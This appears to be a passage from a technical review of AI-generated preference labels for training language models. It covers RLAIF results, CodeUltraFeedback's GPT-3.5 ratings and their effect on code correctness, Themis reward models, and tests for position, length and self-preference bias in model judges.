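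| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled student preferred to imitation only | 71% | 63% |
| Human-labelled student preferred to imitation only | 73% | 64% |
| AI-labelled student preferred to human-labelled student | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the AI-labelled and human-labelled students was statistically significant. For harmless chat, raters marked each answer separately and judged 88% of the AI-labelled student's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled student and 64% for imitation alone.

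Length explains part of these gains. Both trained students wrote summaries averaging more than 160 characters, while the imitation-only model averaged 132. When Lee and colleagues used a regression to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length, the 71% and 73% fell to 59% and 61%, so more than half of each student's lead over 50% was associated with longer summaries. The two kinds of label still performed about equally, with a length-adjusted head-to-head win rate of 47%.

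An off-the-shelf language model helped choose the final version of each student, including the one trained on human labels, so the experiment didn't purely compare people with a model. The team also tried a fourth dataset but set it aside because neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after adjusting for length.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, but the students' results did not show the same gaps. On held-out human choices between summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was right 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful chat, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%.

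In another comparison, labels from a basic prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning produced one with 74.2%. But raters preferred the student trained with the second set of labels 59% of the time. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor substitute for training the student and evaluating its output.

The teacher's size also affected the students less than its agreement with people would suggest. PaLM 2 L matched the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. Raters preferred the students trained on these labels to the imitation-only model 71% and 68% of the time respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues sampled sixteen written rationales for each pair and averaged the verdicts, which lowered agreement to as little as 72.8% at the most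 random setting. The sampled rationales may have been worse, but averaging one teacher's verdicts does not provide a second source of judgement.

### Could the student just imitate the teacher?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many open models had learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on rankings from the stronger GPT-4. A strong model that can rank answers can also write them, so a gain in the second stage might mean only that the imitation data was weak.

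They tested this on a fixed set of chat requests. One student imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all of them. Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% and was then trained with DPO on GPT-4's rankings for the rest. A third only imitated GPT-4. Adding the rankings usually gave a large improvement over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, more than ten points in some cases. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 both wrote the imitation data and ranked the pairs, the ranking stage added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave the same pattern.

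GPT-4, which had ranked the training pairs, also scored the students' results using the same prompt, and no people judged them. That should have helped the students trained on its rankings, which makes their failure to win more surprising. It could also have helped the students that imitated GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues had noticed that simulated annotators preferred answers from their own underlying model, so some of the advantage of imitating GPT-4 may come from its preference for its own style.

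Sharma and colleagues illustrate one reason for the result with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile for quality and the student's on the 40th. Even with perfect labels on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, a student trained on preferences does worse than one that imitates the teacher, because the pairs contain hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. If the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher, preference training could outperform imitation.

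They warn against extending the argument to human feedback. People find it tiring to write long, detailed answers but easy to recognise them, so models can learn things from human rankings that human-written examples lack. For a model, comparing two long answers may take more work than writing one.

The objection also doesn't undermine the central result of Lee and colleagues. Their AI-labelled and human-labelled students started from the same model, so a weak start can't explain why they performed equally well. But the objection does raise a question about the 71% win rate over imitation alone. For summaries, the baseline imitated Reddit users, and Lee and colleagues did not include a comparison with a student that imitated PaLM 2 L.

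### A very small labeller

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (ICLR 2025), tested the opposite extreme, a labeller with only 125 million parameters (OPT-125M). They trained it on the human labels for part of a chat dataset and had it label the rest. They then trained student models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on either its labels or the original human labels for the same pairs.

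The small model matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but students trained on its labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better. The main measure was a score from a large separate reward model. GPT-4 also compared the students' answers to 100 requests and rated them about even. Tao and Li did not ask people to judge the students, so the evidence of parity comes from two other models.

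This labeller was also not an independent substitute for people, since it had learned from human labels on the same dataset. That helps explain why it trained a better student than GPT-4 did, which had only a prompt to work from. A developer can use a limited set of human labels to train a labeller like this one, then have it label many more pairs. With human labels on only a sixteenth of the data, the results were still close to those with full human labelling.

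Most of the small model's errors seem to have been on close calls, where a wrong ranking does much less damage than placing a bad answer above a good one. Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge each of 200 pairs ten times. GPT-4 gave its most common answer 84% of the time on pairs where the small model agreed with the human label, but only 66% of the time where it disagreed. On the disagreements, the separate reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time.

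A student trained only on pairs where the small model contradicted the human label still improved, from a score of about 2.2 with no fine-tuning to 4.0, compared with 4.8 for the full set. Each student first learned to imitate the answers its labeller preferred, so some of the gain must come from learning to write chat answers of any kind. The improvement therefore doesn't show that reversed labels work.

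### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Lee and colleagues pooled human and AI labels for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone. For a developer who has both, the human-labelled pairs are more useful for measuring the teacher's errors.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this by collecting both a human and an AI label for a small set of pairs. They then correct the DPO loss:

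corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the small set).

The term in brackets estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss, and subtracting it removes the distortion on average. In the length example, the teacher preferred program A 45% of the time and developers preferred it 60% of the time. A sample with both labels would show the 15-point shortfall, which could then be added back. If a different model wrote the answers in the small set, the method also reweights them to resemble the main data.

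Unlike extra AI labels, this correction can remove a systematic error. It takes fewer human labels when the teacher agrees with people more often. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, correcting a teacher that disagrees with people on 4% of pairs takes a quarter as many human labels as correcting one that disagrees on 16%, for the same contribution to the error.

Their experiments test an easier problem. They made the "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the reference labels at random, then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, where GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels, ordinary DPO on the mixture beat the starting model 83.9% of the time, the corrected version 93.3%, and training on entirely correct labels 96.1%. The correction recovered most of the loss, but random flips at that rate only weaken a preference, for example from 0.8 to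 0.56, without reversing it. The experiments therefore don't show how well the correction handles a teacher that favours length.

Other developers use people to guide the teacher during labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which human-verified labels guide large-scale annotation by models, while the human annotators use strong language models and other tools. Under this arrangement, comparing human labels directly with AI labels makes less sense than it did in 2023.

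### What carries over to code

The flip formula also applies to code, including to labels from tests. A test that sometimes fails because a server is slow produces nearly random flips. A test suite that never tries a list with duplicates produces a systematic error, because it passes program C every time. Rerunning the same suite removes the random flips but not the systematic error.

The agreement figures apply less well to code. A teacher that matches the majority on 65% of chat answers is about as good as another crowdworker, but 65% is too low for picking the correct program when a test could identify it. Where tests are practical, a developer could also use them in place of the human labels in Xia and colleagues' correction. This would fix errors about correctness but not those about readability.

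Sharma and colleagues' challenge applies to any code model that has a stronger teacher. Rankings should get credit only for what they add after the model has been trained to imitate that teacher. Cai and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that rankings can improve a code model beyond what imitation achieves, but their labels came from tests, so they don't show that a teacher's rankings would help as much.

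Opinion is harder to avoid in tasks such as code review, because no test can decide which of two review comments is more useful. A developer therefore has to worry about the teacher model's preferences, much as with chat. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes RLAIF as promising for code review because human feedback is scarce.

For correctness, *RightDiff* (2026) gives the teacher a narrower role. Its code pairs come from a dataset whose makers inserted bugs into working programs, so they knew which version was better before any model judged it. They also removed comments about the errors so that a reward model could not use them to pick the winner. A large Qwen3.5 model then compares the two versions, writes criteria for judging them and gives a verdict. The developers discard the analysis if its verdict contradicts the known label or if it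 quotes text that isn't in the programs. This keeps the teacher's wrong verdicts out of the training data but also removes the pairs that the teacher finds hardest.

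## CodeUltraFeedback: a model rates code on five qualities

Tests can't measure qualities such as readability, so labels for them have to come from judgment. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to produce these labels. They took 10,000 programming instructions from a public dataset and assigned 2,000 to each of five qualities: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and coding style. Four models answered each instruction, and GPT-3.5 rated the answers on the assigned quality.

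### From ratings to training pairs

The team drew the four models at random from a pool of 14, which included GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 and open models such as CodeLlama, WizardCoder and Mistral. Each model's prompt also contained one of ten short principles that ChatGPT had written about the assigned quality. The team drew a principle separately for each model, so the four answers to one instruction often followed different principles, which may explain some of the differences in their ratings.

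GPT-3.5 read all four answers in one prompt and gave each a rating from 1 to 5 with a written reason. This let it compare the answers directly, but the order in which they appeared could have affected the ratings.

One instruction was to write a ternary search in Python, which splits the search range into three at each step, and to illustrate each critical stage. On readability, GPT-3.5 gave GPT-4's answer a 5, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's a 4, Mistral-7B's a 3 and CodeLlama-13B's a 2. These ratings could give six preference labels, one for each pair of answers. Weyssow and colleagues used only the highest and lowest, so this instruction gives a single label ranking GPT-4's answer above CodeLlama-13B's.

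Pairing the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one protects against small rating errors. A pair rated 5 and 2 keeps its order even if both ratings are off by one point. However, the two middle answers are unused, and a 5 over a 2 counts the same in training as a 4 over a 3. When several answers tied for the highest or lowest rating, the team picked one at random. Such ties were probably common with only five possible ratings, and if all four answers got a 3, the resulting label would be random.

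### What the readability rubric rewards

GPT-3.5 used a written rubric for each quality. Under the readability rubric, the judge assesses how comments and documentation help a reader understand the code. Three of the rubric's four criteria and every step of its scale mention comments or documentation. Code scores 1 if it is hard to follow and has few or no helpful comments, and it needs clear, concise and comprehensive comments to score 5.

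In the ternary-search example, GPT-3.5 called CodeLlama-13B's code clear but gave it a 2 because the comments were minimal and didn't discuss where ternary search is useful. That instruction asked for an illustration of each stage, so the task required some commentary. But the same rubric applied to all 2,000 readability instructions. An uncommented version of program A, the one-line function from the earlier example, would fit the rubric's description of a 2, although many developers would find it easy to read.

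A student can therefore earn a better readability rating by adding comments without changing the code. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues have separately tested how comments affect models that compare code. Length seems to have mattered less, since the best-rated answers in the dataset were only slightly longer than the worst-rated ones.

### How GPT-3.5 rated itself and the others

The table shows GPT-3.5's average ratings for six of the 14 models.

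| Model that wrote the answers | All five qualities | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.98 | 4.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.69 | 3.71 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 3.39 | 3.44 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 3.36 | 3.46 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 2.98 | 3.18 |
| WizardLM-7B | 2.62 | 2.69 |

Weyssow and colleagues report that for 73% of instructions, the best-rated answer came from a model other than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They take this as a sign that a student trained on the data won't simply copy one model. But each instruction was answered by only four models, drawn at random from 14, so about half of the instructions had no answer from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When at least one of the two did answer, one of them was rated best more than half the time. Knowing which model wrote an answer therefore still helps predict its label to some extent, though far less than in PanGu-Coder2, where the teacher's program always won.

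GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4 above itself and itself above the other twelve models. This ranking doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 favoured its own answers, because a rating combines the quality of an answer with any bias the judge has towards it. The 3.69 GPT-3.5 gave itself could be a fair score, or a fair 3.5 plus 0.19 of favouritism, and GPT-4 would come out ahead either way. Controlled tests of self-preference can tell these apart because they include an independent measure of quality.

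Using GPT-4 as a second judge gives a partial check on whether GPT-3.5 favours its own answers. CodeUltraFeedback sets aside 500 instructions as a benchmark, CodeUltraFeedback-Bench, on which a judge rates each answer separately from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference answer. With GPT-4's answers as references, GPT-3.5 led WizardCoder-33B by 0.92 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and by 0.60 when GPT-4 was, as one would expect if GPT-3.5 favoured itself. But its lead over CodeLlama-34B was smaller when it was the judge (1.34 points) than when GPT-4 was (1.99), so self-preference alone doesn't explain the differences between the two judges.

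### What happened when the judge changed

The student was CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, one of the weaker models in the pool. The team first trained it to imitate about 96,000 answers that GPT-4 had written to other instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then applied DPO to 9,500 pairs taken from GPT-3.5's ratings. They also tried each stage by itself. The table gives average benchmark scores, all with GPT-4's answers as references.

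| Student | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Imitation only | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO only | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |

Adding DPO to imitation raised the student's score from 5.83 to 7.08 when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but only from 5.84 to 5.85 when GPT-4 was. The instructions and references were the same, so the difference comes from the judge. The student had almost caught up with GPT-3.5, which scored 7.18, by GPT-3.5's own ratings, but was still 1.5 points behind it by GPT-4's.

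The student model may have learned to match GPT-3.5's preferences. GPT-3.5 both labelled the training pairs and judged the result, as GPT-4 did in AlpacaFarm, so anything it overrates, such as heavy commenting, would raise the student's score.

GPT-4's scores may also reflect its own preferences. Imitation raised the student's score by 1.12 points when GPT-4 was the judge, but by only 0.37 when GPT-3.5 was. GPT-4 had written both the answers that the student imitated and the references. Under each judge, most of the gain came from the training stage that used that judge's own output. Weyssow and colleagues also noticed that when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as judge, the larger CodeLlama models scored lower, while WizardCoder-33B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored higher. They suggest that GPT-4 may favour certain styles of answer.

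Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that judges can favour students in this way. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 general prompts, trained a separate student to imitate each set of answers, and used all three models to judge the students against each other. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. With students built on Mistral-7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, roughly what you'd get if each student won 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other did. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was about zero, so the bias depends on which models are involved. These students were trained only by imitation, so the result bears more directly on GPT-4's high marks for the imitation stage than on GPT-3.5's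 high marks for DPO.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but training on GPT-3.5's labels did improve the student's code by GPT-4's ratings too. DPO without imitation raised the student's score from GPT-4 by 0.36 points, about a quarter of the 1.33-point gain in its score from GPT-3.5. The gain in GPT-4's score disappeared when the student had already imitated GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat, where rankings added little once a student had imitated a strong enough model.

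In the journal version of the paper, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2026) report that training improved the student's scores by 22.7% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 29.7% with GPT-4. In the 2024 results, the 29.7% gain (5.46 to 7.08) came from GPT-3.5 judging against GPT-4's references, while GPT-4's own ratings rose by 23.9%. All these percentages compare the trained student with the untrained one, so they include the imitation stage and don't show how little DPO then added to GPT-4's ratings.

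### The human check

Two authors rated 100 of the final student's answers, 20 for each quality, on the benchmark's ten-point scale. Weyssow and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within two points, and the table gives Cohen's kappa on that basis.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 and first author-rater | GPT-3.5 and second author-rater | The two author-raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
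| Explanation | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Efficiency | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Readability | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Style | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On explanation, readability and style, GPT-3.5 agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. This could happen if its ratings tended to fall between theirs, since a 7 is within two points of both a 5 and a 9. On following instructions, which accounts for a fifth of the dataset's labels, GPT-3.5 agreed with the people much less than they agreed with each other.

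The two-point allowance makes these figures weak evidence about preference labels. For example, a person might rate program A at 8 and program B at 7, while GPT-3.5 rates A at 6 and B at 8. Both of GPT-3.5's ratings are within two points of the person's, so this counts as full agreement, but they would produce the opposite preference label.

Twenty answers per quality is also a very small sample. If two raters used only the top half of the scale, and used it evenly, their scores would be within two points of each other 76% of the time by chance. One more disagreement among the 20 answers would then lower kappa by about 0.2, roughly the difference between 0.83 and 0.64 on readability.

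The check also tested a different task from the one that produced the labels. To make the training labels, GPT-3.5 rated four models' answers together on a five-point scale, with no reference. In the check, it rated single answers against a reference, and all of them came from a student already trained on its preferences. The human raters had also designed the dataset, so their idea of good code may have matched the rubrics.

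GPT-4's ratings agreed with the two authors' less than GPT-3.5's did on every quality except following instructions, with kappas between 0.37 and 0.62. Weyssow and colleagues explain that GPT-4 spread its ratings more evenly, while the human raters tended to give high ones. This somewhat supports the idea that GPT-4 was the unusual judge. But no human rated the imitation-only student, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed the improvement that GPT-3.5's ratings showed after DPO.

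### What DPO did to correctness

The five qualities did not include correctness. To see whether training had affected correctness, the team ran the student models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests.

| Student | Problems solved on one attempt | Problems solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.2% | 54.9% |
| Imitation only | 45.6% | 79.3% |
| DPO only | 35.8% | 70.1% |
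| Imitation, then DPO | 36.7% | 69.5% |

Training the student to imitate GPT-4 raised its single-attempt score by 12.4 points. DPO on GPT-3.5's preferences then lowered it by 8.9, leaving the student worse at writing working code than it was after imitation alone. The journal version reports the remaining 3.5-point gain as a relative improvement of 10.5%, which is accurate as a comparison with the untrained student.

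Weyssow and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to DPO's objective, which favours the preferred answers whether or not they work. The team also asked both judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the final student's HumanEval+ programs for correctness, with the unit tests included in the prompt. GPT-4 rated passing programs clearly higher than failing ones, while GPT-3.5 rated the two groups about the same.

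This suggests another reason for GPT-4's flat benchmark score. DPO may have improved the comments and explanations while adding bugs, and if GPT-4 detected the bugs, they could have offset the improvements in its ratings. GPT-4's ratings put the four students in nearly the same order as HumanEval+ does, whereas GPT-3.5's put the imitation-only student, the best at writing correct code, below both students trained with DPO. But GPT-4 rated the final student level with the imitation-only one despite the gap in correctness, so bugs can't have been the only thing affecting its ratings.

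Where tests exist, a developer can use them to stop preferences from overriding correctness. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing code rewards on execution wherever possible. It describes Posterior-GRPO, a method that uses another model's scores to reward a student's reasoning, but only when the resulting code is correct. A similar rule in CodeUltraFeedback would have prevented programs that fail tests from being preferred for their comments, although many of its instructions are open-ended and have no tests.

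### Themis: several qualities, without one model's ratings

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained code reward models on more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security in eight programming languages. Many of the pairs came from commits, the recorded changes that developers make to a project. If a developer changed a file to fix a security flaw, for example, the new version became the preferred program and the old version the rejected one. The team kept only changes that the project had accepted and not later undone. Other pairs came from programming contests, where tests and timings show which program is better, and from working programs that the team had inserted bugs into.

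This removes the main weakness of CodeUltraFeedback, since no single model's ratings decide which program ranks higher. Readability also means more than good commenting. The terms the team used to find readability changes include removing dead code, simplifying and reducing duplication, and such changes often make a program shorter. Still, several language models had to agree that each commit had one clear purpose, and a model wrote the instruction for each pair of programs.

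Paul and colleagues also told the reward model which quality to score. Of the training pairs, 65% came with a prompt naming a single quality, 20% with a prompt listing all five, and 15% with no prompt. On their benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version chose the right program 89.8% of the time when the prompt named the quality and 88.2% when it listed all five. A version trained without these prompts scored 87.9%, so most of the accuracy came from the data.

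Paul and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 91.8%. The best earlier reward model they tested, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 81.2%. The gap was wider on qualities other than correctness, such as speed, where the scores were 85.0% and 67.1%. Reward models that write out a rating, as GPT-3.5 did for CodeUltraFeedback, often did badly, and one with 14 billion parameters averaged 45.4%. Paul and colleagues say this is because written ratings are coarse and often can't separate two similar programs.

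Training on several qualities helped with each of them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability and 58.8% on speed. One trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1% on readability, compared with 86.1% for a model of the same size trained on all five qualities. CodeUltraFeedback's student models had no correctness labels, so they missed any such benefit from learning correctness alongside the other qualities.

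The readability scores may overstate how well Themis judges readability. More than 90% of the benchmark's readability pairs came from commits chosen by the same process as the training data, though from different projects and later dates. A reward model could do well on them partly by learning to recognize recently tidied files. On a separate test, which used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool a judge, the largest model still chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language. Paul and colleagues tested how well their models rank programs, but they did not train a student on the scores. At that step, CodeLlama lost much of its gain in correctness when it was trained on GPT-3.5's labels.

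## Tests for position bias and other irrelevant cues

In CodeUltraFeedback, GPT-3.5 rated all four answers to an instruction in one prompt, so their order may have affected its ratings. A developer can test this by reordering the answers and checking whether the ratings change, without knowing which answer is best. The same kind of test works for other cues that have no bearing on quality, such as an angry tone or a claim that most people prefer one answer.

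### Counting changed verdicts

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports twelve such tests on fifteen judges. Most of the material comes from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Each item is a question with two answers, one labelled better. The judge picks an answer, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, and the judge picks again.

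Some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't, because models answer partly at random. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted those chance changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat.

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts on a repeat, and a cue would by itself change 20. On the altered prompts, chance undoes about 2 of those 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 verdicts, so the researchers see 26 changes and report an excess of 16 over the repeats. In general, if a cue changes a share q of verdicts and chance changes a share r, the excess is q(1 − 2r). AlpacaFarm's random flips shrank a preference by the same factor, 1 − 2r. If chance changes as many verdicts on the altered prompts as on the repeats, the excess can understate the cue's effect but not overstate it.

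Subtracting the changes that occur on a plain repeat makes a large difference for some judges. Qwen3.8-27B changed 15 of 100 verdicts when the two answers swapped places and 9 of 100 on a plain repeat. Clef, a cheaper judge that Cloudflare made from the same model, changed 14 on a swap and none on a repeat. A developer who counted only the changes on a swap would rate the two about equal, even though most of Qwen's changes are noise and all of Clef's come from the order.

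The tests also need controls. Lukassen and colleagues added a note saying that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. This changed up to 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, so small effects of other notes mean little. Another test replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense, which should matter to the judge. Without a test like this, a judge that ignores what it reads could look robust. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react to the nonsense in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, and five language models from 2026 failed in 2 to 10 of 100.

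### Separating preference from position

A count of changed verdicts doesn't show which position a judge favours, or how strongly. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured both by asking for verdicts on a five-point scale. A verdict of +2 means the answer in first place is much better, 0 is a tie, and −2 means the answer in second place is much better. If q is the judge's preference for a particular answer and b is its preference for the first place, then

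forward verdict = q + b, and reverse verdict = −q + b.

The sign of q flips because the answer has moved to second place, while b stays with the place. Solving for each gives

q = (forward − reverse) / 2, and b = (forward + reverse) / 2.

Suppose a teacher compares the one-line program A with the twelve-line program B. It answers +2 when A comes first and +1 when B comes first, now rating B slightly better. Then q is 0.5 and b is 1.5, so the teacher slightly prefers A, but position affects its answers three times as much as that preference does. A teacher that answered +2 and then −2 would have a q of 2 and no slot bias. Both teachers answer +2 when A comes first, so testing only that order can't distinguish them.

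The method is less accurate at the ends of the scale. If q and b were both 1.5, the teacher would need to answer +3, but the scale stops at +2. The teacher would answer +2 and then 0, and the formulas would give 1 for both values.

Gondara and colleagues had three judges compare 500 answers to general instructions with a reference answer, in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each had a slot bias of −0.33, a mild preference for the answer shown second. The 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano had a bias of +0.89 towards the answer shown first. Averaging over the two orders would not have made Nemotron a good judge, because even with the slot bias removed, its preferences had a correlation of only 0.10 with GPT-4's quality ratings of the same answers, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen.

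The judges also compared 4,000 answers with exact copies, where any verdict except a tie must come from position. Nemotron called a tie only 42.3% of the time, and its average verdict was +0.92, almost the same as the estimate from the swaps. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie at least 95% of the time, although both had shown a position bias on answers that differed. This test is easy to run, but it catches only severe cases.

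### Position effects in recent judges

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in judges of chat assistants in 2023. To see what has changed since, Lukassen and colleagues compared two older models with five language models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer in one pass and write no text. Most are language models that a developer has fine-tuned for the purpose. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed when the two answers in each of 439 pairs swapped places.

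| Judge | All changes | Changes beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26 | 21 |
| Five language models of 2026 | 4 to 15 | 1 to 6 |
| Eight typed decision models | 8 to 24 | 8 to 24 |

Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but the order still influenced the typed decision models, so prompt wording isn't a reliable way to prevent position bias. Typed decision models are attractive as labellers because a typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as a 2026 language model.

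The typed decision models also differed in the direction of their bias. Tev1 leaned towards the answer shown second, and Solar Decide towards the one shown first. Perplexity Decider changed 8 verdicts in 100 when the order changed but had no overall lean, apparently because it favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. An average position bias near zero can hide these changes, so it helps to check both the average and the number of changed verdicts.

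*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test suite called SAGE and reports much higher figures. On 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts 76.2% of the time, Qwen3-4B 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25.3%. All three are small or lightweight models. These figures count changes from a win to a tie and include changes that simply repeating the comparison would have produced, so they aren't comparable with the right-hand column above.

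The result in *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Lukassen and colleagues. *BayesJudge* tested three judge models on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders, with the models' randomness set to zero.

| Judge | Chose first place both times | Chose second place both times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
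| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted a model that separates summary quality from each judge's order effect. They estimated that, excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%.

### Close pairs or different models?

One possible explanation is that the summaries were harder to tell apart. Closeness matters because, in the formulas above, the order can change which answer wins only if the slot bias is at least as large as the preference, and the preference is small on a close pair.

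SAGE tests whether judges give inconsistent verdicts when the order of two answers is swapped, using two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different strength each wrote an answer, while in the hard set Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. All thirteen judges were inconsistent more often on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 7% of pairs to 25%, and GPT-5-Chat's from 14% to 44%. People also found the hard set harder, taking 10.4 minutes per pair instead of 7.3, and their inconsistency rose from 15% to 33%. However, different people judged the two orders, so the human figures reflect disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

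Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in the typed decision models' own probabilities. Across most of their tests, a cue changed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

But closeness can't explain the differences in *BayesJudge*, because all three judges read the same summaries under the same prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders almost twelve times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gondara and colleagues' judges also read the same answers and favored opposite positions. The size and direction of the bias depend on the model, and the bias decides more labels when the pairs are close. This is a problem for training on rankings, because programs that one student wrote for the same request are much more like SAGE's hard set than its easy one.

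It's less clear why Claude Haiku 4.5 did so badly when Claude Haiku 5.5 had an excess of only 6. The model version and the material differed, but the prompt may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for a short explanation before the verdict. Gondara and colleagues also asked for a verdict alone, and the typed decision models never write explanations. So most of the recent judges with a clear position effect had to answer without writing anything first.

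Some models don't fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o wrote explanations and were still swayed by the order, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered Zhang and colleagues with one letter and showed almost no effect. Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of the missing explanation from the effects of other differences between the two kinds of judge. Running one model with and without an explanation on the same pairs would test the explanation's effect directly. Until that is done, developers who read only a single token from the judge to save money should measure the order effect in their own setup.

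The SAGE results also suggest that the order in which answers are shown causes more inconsistency than cycles do. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs, or 30 verdicts when each pair is judged in both orders. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.1 changes per question to form a consistent ranking. An average of 3.75 pairs per question had contradictory verdicts in the two orders, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.35 changes per question for cycles.

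### What the order does to training labels

Position bias does very different damage depending on how a developer arranges the programs. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe it by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + b if A comes first, and s_A − s_B − b if B comes first.

Here s is the score the judge would give each program if position had no effect. Suppose a developer has a teacher model compare programs it wrote with programs the student wrote. On one pair, the teacher would choose the student's program 60% of the time if order had no effect. On evenly matched programs, it chooses whichever comes first 70% of the time. The table shows the predicted results for different ways of collecting labels, assuming the two verdicts on a pair are independent.

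| Procedure | Calls per pair | Pairs kept | Labels favouring the student's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Random order | 1 | 100% | 58% |
| Teacher's program always first | 1 | 100% | 39% |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 100% | 58% |
| Both orders, contradictory pairs discarded | 2 | 44% | 69% |

Position bias only adds label noise when the programs appear in random order. But if the teacher's program always comes first, the bias always favors the same author, and the better program is ranked lower. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this, as with the length preference derived earlier.

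No later analysis of those labels can correct for this either. If the teacher's program always comes first, an order effect of size b predicts exactly the same labels as adding b to the score of every teacher program. Cai, Fan and colleagues prove a general condition for telling the two apart, and a fixed order doesn't meet it. Showing some pairs in both orders does. So does a cycle of comparisons in which A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, because the scores cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving 3b.

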